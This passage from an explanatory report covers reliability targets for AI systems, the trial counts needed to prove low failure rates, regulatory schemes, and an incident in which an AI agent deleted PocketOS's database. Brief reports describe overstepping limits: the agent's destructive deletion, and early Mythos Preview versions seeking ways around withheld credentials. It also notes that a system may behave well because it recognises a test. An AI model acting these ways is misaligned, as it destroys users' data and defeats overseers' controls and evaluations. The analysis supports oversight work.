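| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

For example, a shutdown system that fails once in 200 demands falls within SIL 2. If the pressure gets too high once a year, the system will fail to protect the reactor about once in 200 years. Many railway signalling functions meet SIL 4, though some industries consider it unrealistic.

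The car industry's version of these levels takes account of whether a person can still prevent the harm. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains that engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. These ratings correspond roughly to s, N and m in the formula. A failure that could kill someone in everyday driving needs only the second-lowest of four levels if the driver can easily control it, but the highest if the driver can hardly control it. A carmaker that stops relying on a watching driver therefore has to make the car's systems more reliable.

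According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. Engineers specify an AI system mainly through its training data, so they have no explicit specification to check it against, and they can't review its code as they would with ordinary software. A 2024 technical report suggests some ways to address these problems, and standards bodies are turning it into a formal standard.

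AI was also far too unreliable when Lohn made the comparison in 2020. The best image classifiers then made more than one error per 100 images. One of the least strict reliability targets in aviation is one failure per 1,000 hours, and a system that examines ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to meet it. Today's systems are much better, but an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour still needs a very low error rate per action to fail that rarely.

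### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Without a specification to inspect, developers have to show that an AI system is reliable mainly by trying it out. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below r, they need a run of n independent successes so long that a system with rate r would achieve it only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/r

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The same rule gives the 136 million miles that Waymo would have to drive without a fatal crash. Showing that a machine meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. If one failure occurs during the trials, the number of trials needed rises from 3/r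 to about 4.7/r.

A firm can greatly reduce the evidence it needs by changing the job. The table applies the rule to the insurance firm, with its tolerance of $200 a year.

| Work given to AI | Harmful errors allowed | Error-free trials needed | First system good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 letters, 5% of errors missed | 4% | 75 | Stage B |
| 10,000 claims, 40% missed | 0.001% | 300,000 | Stage E |
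| 10,000 claims, 5% missed | 0.008% | 37,500 | Stage E |
| 10,000 claims where an error costs only $100, 40% missed | 0.05% | 6,000 | Stage D |
| 10,000 claims where an error costs only $100, 5% missed | 0.4% | 750 | Stage D |

With better checking and smaller claims, the firm needs 750 trials instead of 300,000 and can use AI one stage earlier. Supervision and limits on stakes therefore partly substitute for proof that the system is reliable.

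A good system may still fail such a test. Stage E's system makes half as many harmful errors on ordinary claims as the rule allows, but it has only a 22% chance of handling 300,000 ordinary claims without a harmful error.

Large numbers of trials are affordable if a computer can run and mark them. At ten cents each, three million trials would cost $300,000. But if a person had to spend five minutes marking each one, the marking would take 250,000 hours.

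The trials also have to resemble the real work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) ties any claim of reliability to a stated period and operating conditions. If the firm tested its system only on simple claims, even 300,000 successes would reveal little about how it handles disputed ones. Trials can't rule out a system that behaves well because it recognises a test, so a minimum reliability requirement can't replace limits aimed at intent-based dangers.

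Evidence that a system is reliable may lose its value when the system changes. Lundteigen notes that changing a single setting in a conventional safety system may require engineers to revise the original hazard analysis. AI models change much more often. If the insurance firm gets a new model every four months, it handles only about 3,300 claims between updates. It can then never use its own record to show that the error rate is below about 0.09%, which is 90 times the rate it needs.

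Developers can avoid starting over with each new model by keeping their trials and rerunning them. They then have to take care not to gradually tune their models to those trials. For a new use, there are no stored trials to run.

### Four schemes applied to PocketOS

Several proposals would limit AI based on some combination of its capability, autonomy and field of use. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database is a useful case for testing what they would permit.

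Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate performance and autonomy on separate scales in *Levels of AGI* (2023). The autonomy scale runs from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works by itself. Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower level. PocketOS could have let the model work as an agent in the staging environment and only as a consultant on anything connected to live data. But the scales describe systems and don't set rules, so what PocketOS did was also consistent with them.

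*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes restricting access to AI in three tiers. Anyone could use AI for learning. AI for exploration would require more identification and monitoring as capability rises. Frontier AI would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records kept and the provider able to withdraw the service. Regulators would rate each system on capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety, and the highest rating would determine its tier.

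PocketOS's agent would probably fall in the top tier, because it acted on outside systems with delegated authority and ran on one of the leading models of early 2026. Once vetted, PocketOS could still have used the agent and given it the same overly broad key, because the tiers govern who may use a system, not which tools and data it can reach. Records would have helped explain the loss afterwards, but no provider could have withdrawn the service within nine seconds.

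The tiers also share the main weakness of a ceiling, which is that they restrict access as capability rises even where risk falls. Toh and Jain require access to stay level or narrow as capability rises, until it reaches zero at a fixed maximum. They treat this as equivalent to allowing the broadest access that keeps expected risk within a tolerance, but the two rules agree only if risk rises with capability. On the insurance firm's claims, accident risk falls as the system improves, so the tolerance rule would widen access while the other rule would narrow it.

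In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers can avoid this combination by limiting any one of the three. A robotic lawnmower, for instance, is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is intelligent only in its own field.

For PocketOS, limiting autonomy could mean confining the agent to a test copy, and limiting generality could mean using a model that edits code but can't operate a cloud platform. Either would have prevented the deletion. Limiting intelligence is less promising because weaker models generally make more errors, though one might have stopped at the credentials problem. Even a system that lacks two of these three properties can kill people, as the Therac-25 did.

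A scheme for computer networks deals with accidents most directly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 sources on AI agents that help run networks and IT systems, and proposes a contract for each level of autonomy. Each contract lists the tools the agent may use to read information, the tools it may use to change things, and the checks it can't bypass. It also limits how much the agent may do and sets requirements for gradual rollout, reversal and audit.

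Under such a contract, PocketOS's agent could have read the logs and drafted a repair, but before deleting a storage volume it would have needed to pass an independent check and have a way to restore the data. The contract is a proposal, and nobody has shown how much it would reduce accidents. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence about agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults, but much less about agents that make changes, whose errors usually do more harm.

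### What current rules cover

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of limit. One part applies to AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act sets no maximum failure rates like those in aviation.

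Its list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling ordinary insurance claims, so the invented firm could probably move from stage B to stage C without taking on any of these duties.

The duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery.

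Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act's preamble lists major accidents among the systemic risks and says that a model's reliability, autonomy and access to tools affect these risks. Developers of the largest models therefore have to consider accidents, but the amount of computation normally triggers their duties, rather than evidence that a model makes harmful errors.

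AI companies' own frameworks also rely on capability thresholds, but for other dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It is meant to address severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers misuse, the automation of AI research and models that might undermine human control.

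Neither version has a threshold for how often a model causes harm by mistake, and there is no such threshold for internal use either. DeepMind's framework covers some large internal deployments because of what a highly capable model might do there, not because of its error rate. Anthropic's risk ratings consider internal use but exclude honest mistakes. An agent could delete a developer's own data every week without crossing any of these thresholds.

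### Keeping use within the limits

Limits on use work only if people follow them. A programmer in a hurry may give an agent a key with broad permissions because a narrow one takes longer to set up, and may forget to cancel it afterwards. Written instructions are a weak remedy, since they failed to restrain PocketOS's agent. Enforced permissions work better. For example, a cloud platform can issue keys that expire after a day, and a payment system can reject any claim above $100 that only an AI system has approved. These controls must operate outside the model, because a model may search for a way around them, as early versions of Mythos Preview did when staff withheld credentials.

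Making actions reversible, as Railway did with deletions, reduces the damage when permissions turn out to be too broad. A bank could also delay large payments so that they can be cancelled. People then need to approve only irreversible actions in advance. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, which would mean about eight approvals per 1,000 calls. Reviewers might also take rare, important requests more seriously than a stream of harmless ones. But somebody must recognise which actions are irreversible, and a firm may not know that deleting a volume also deletes its backups.

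Limits on use are harder to define for general-purpose systems. An aircraft part has a fixed function, but an office worker may ask the same model to draft a speech and correct the accounts. A regulator could approve a particular combination of model, tools and job, such as settling claims below $100 with stated checks. The AI Act takes a step in this direction by giving a company the duties of a provider if it starts using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, though this helps only if the company notices that its use has changed.

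Regulators would also find out about many uses late. Only a few companies train leading models, but any firm can connect one to its database in an afternoon. Limits may therefore work best on the services that agents act through. When Railway began to delay deletions, it protected all its customers, including those who had never thought about the danger. A regulator could require such delays from the main cloud and payment companies without inspecting each of their customers.

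Staged release gives developers time to find errors before most users encounter them, but rare errors take a long time to appear. Suppose a developer first offers a new model to 1% of its customers, who run 10,000 sessions a day. A flaw that destroys data once in 100,000 sessions would take ten days to appear, on average. By the 3/r rule, the developer would need 30 days without data loss to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. If competitors release new models every few months, the developer will be under pressure to run a shorter trial. A two-day trial would reliably reveal only flaws that occur at least once in about 7,000 sessions.
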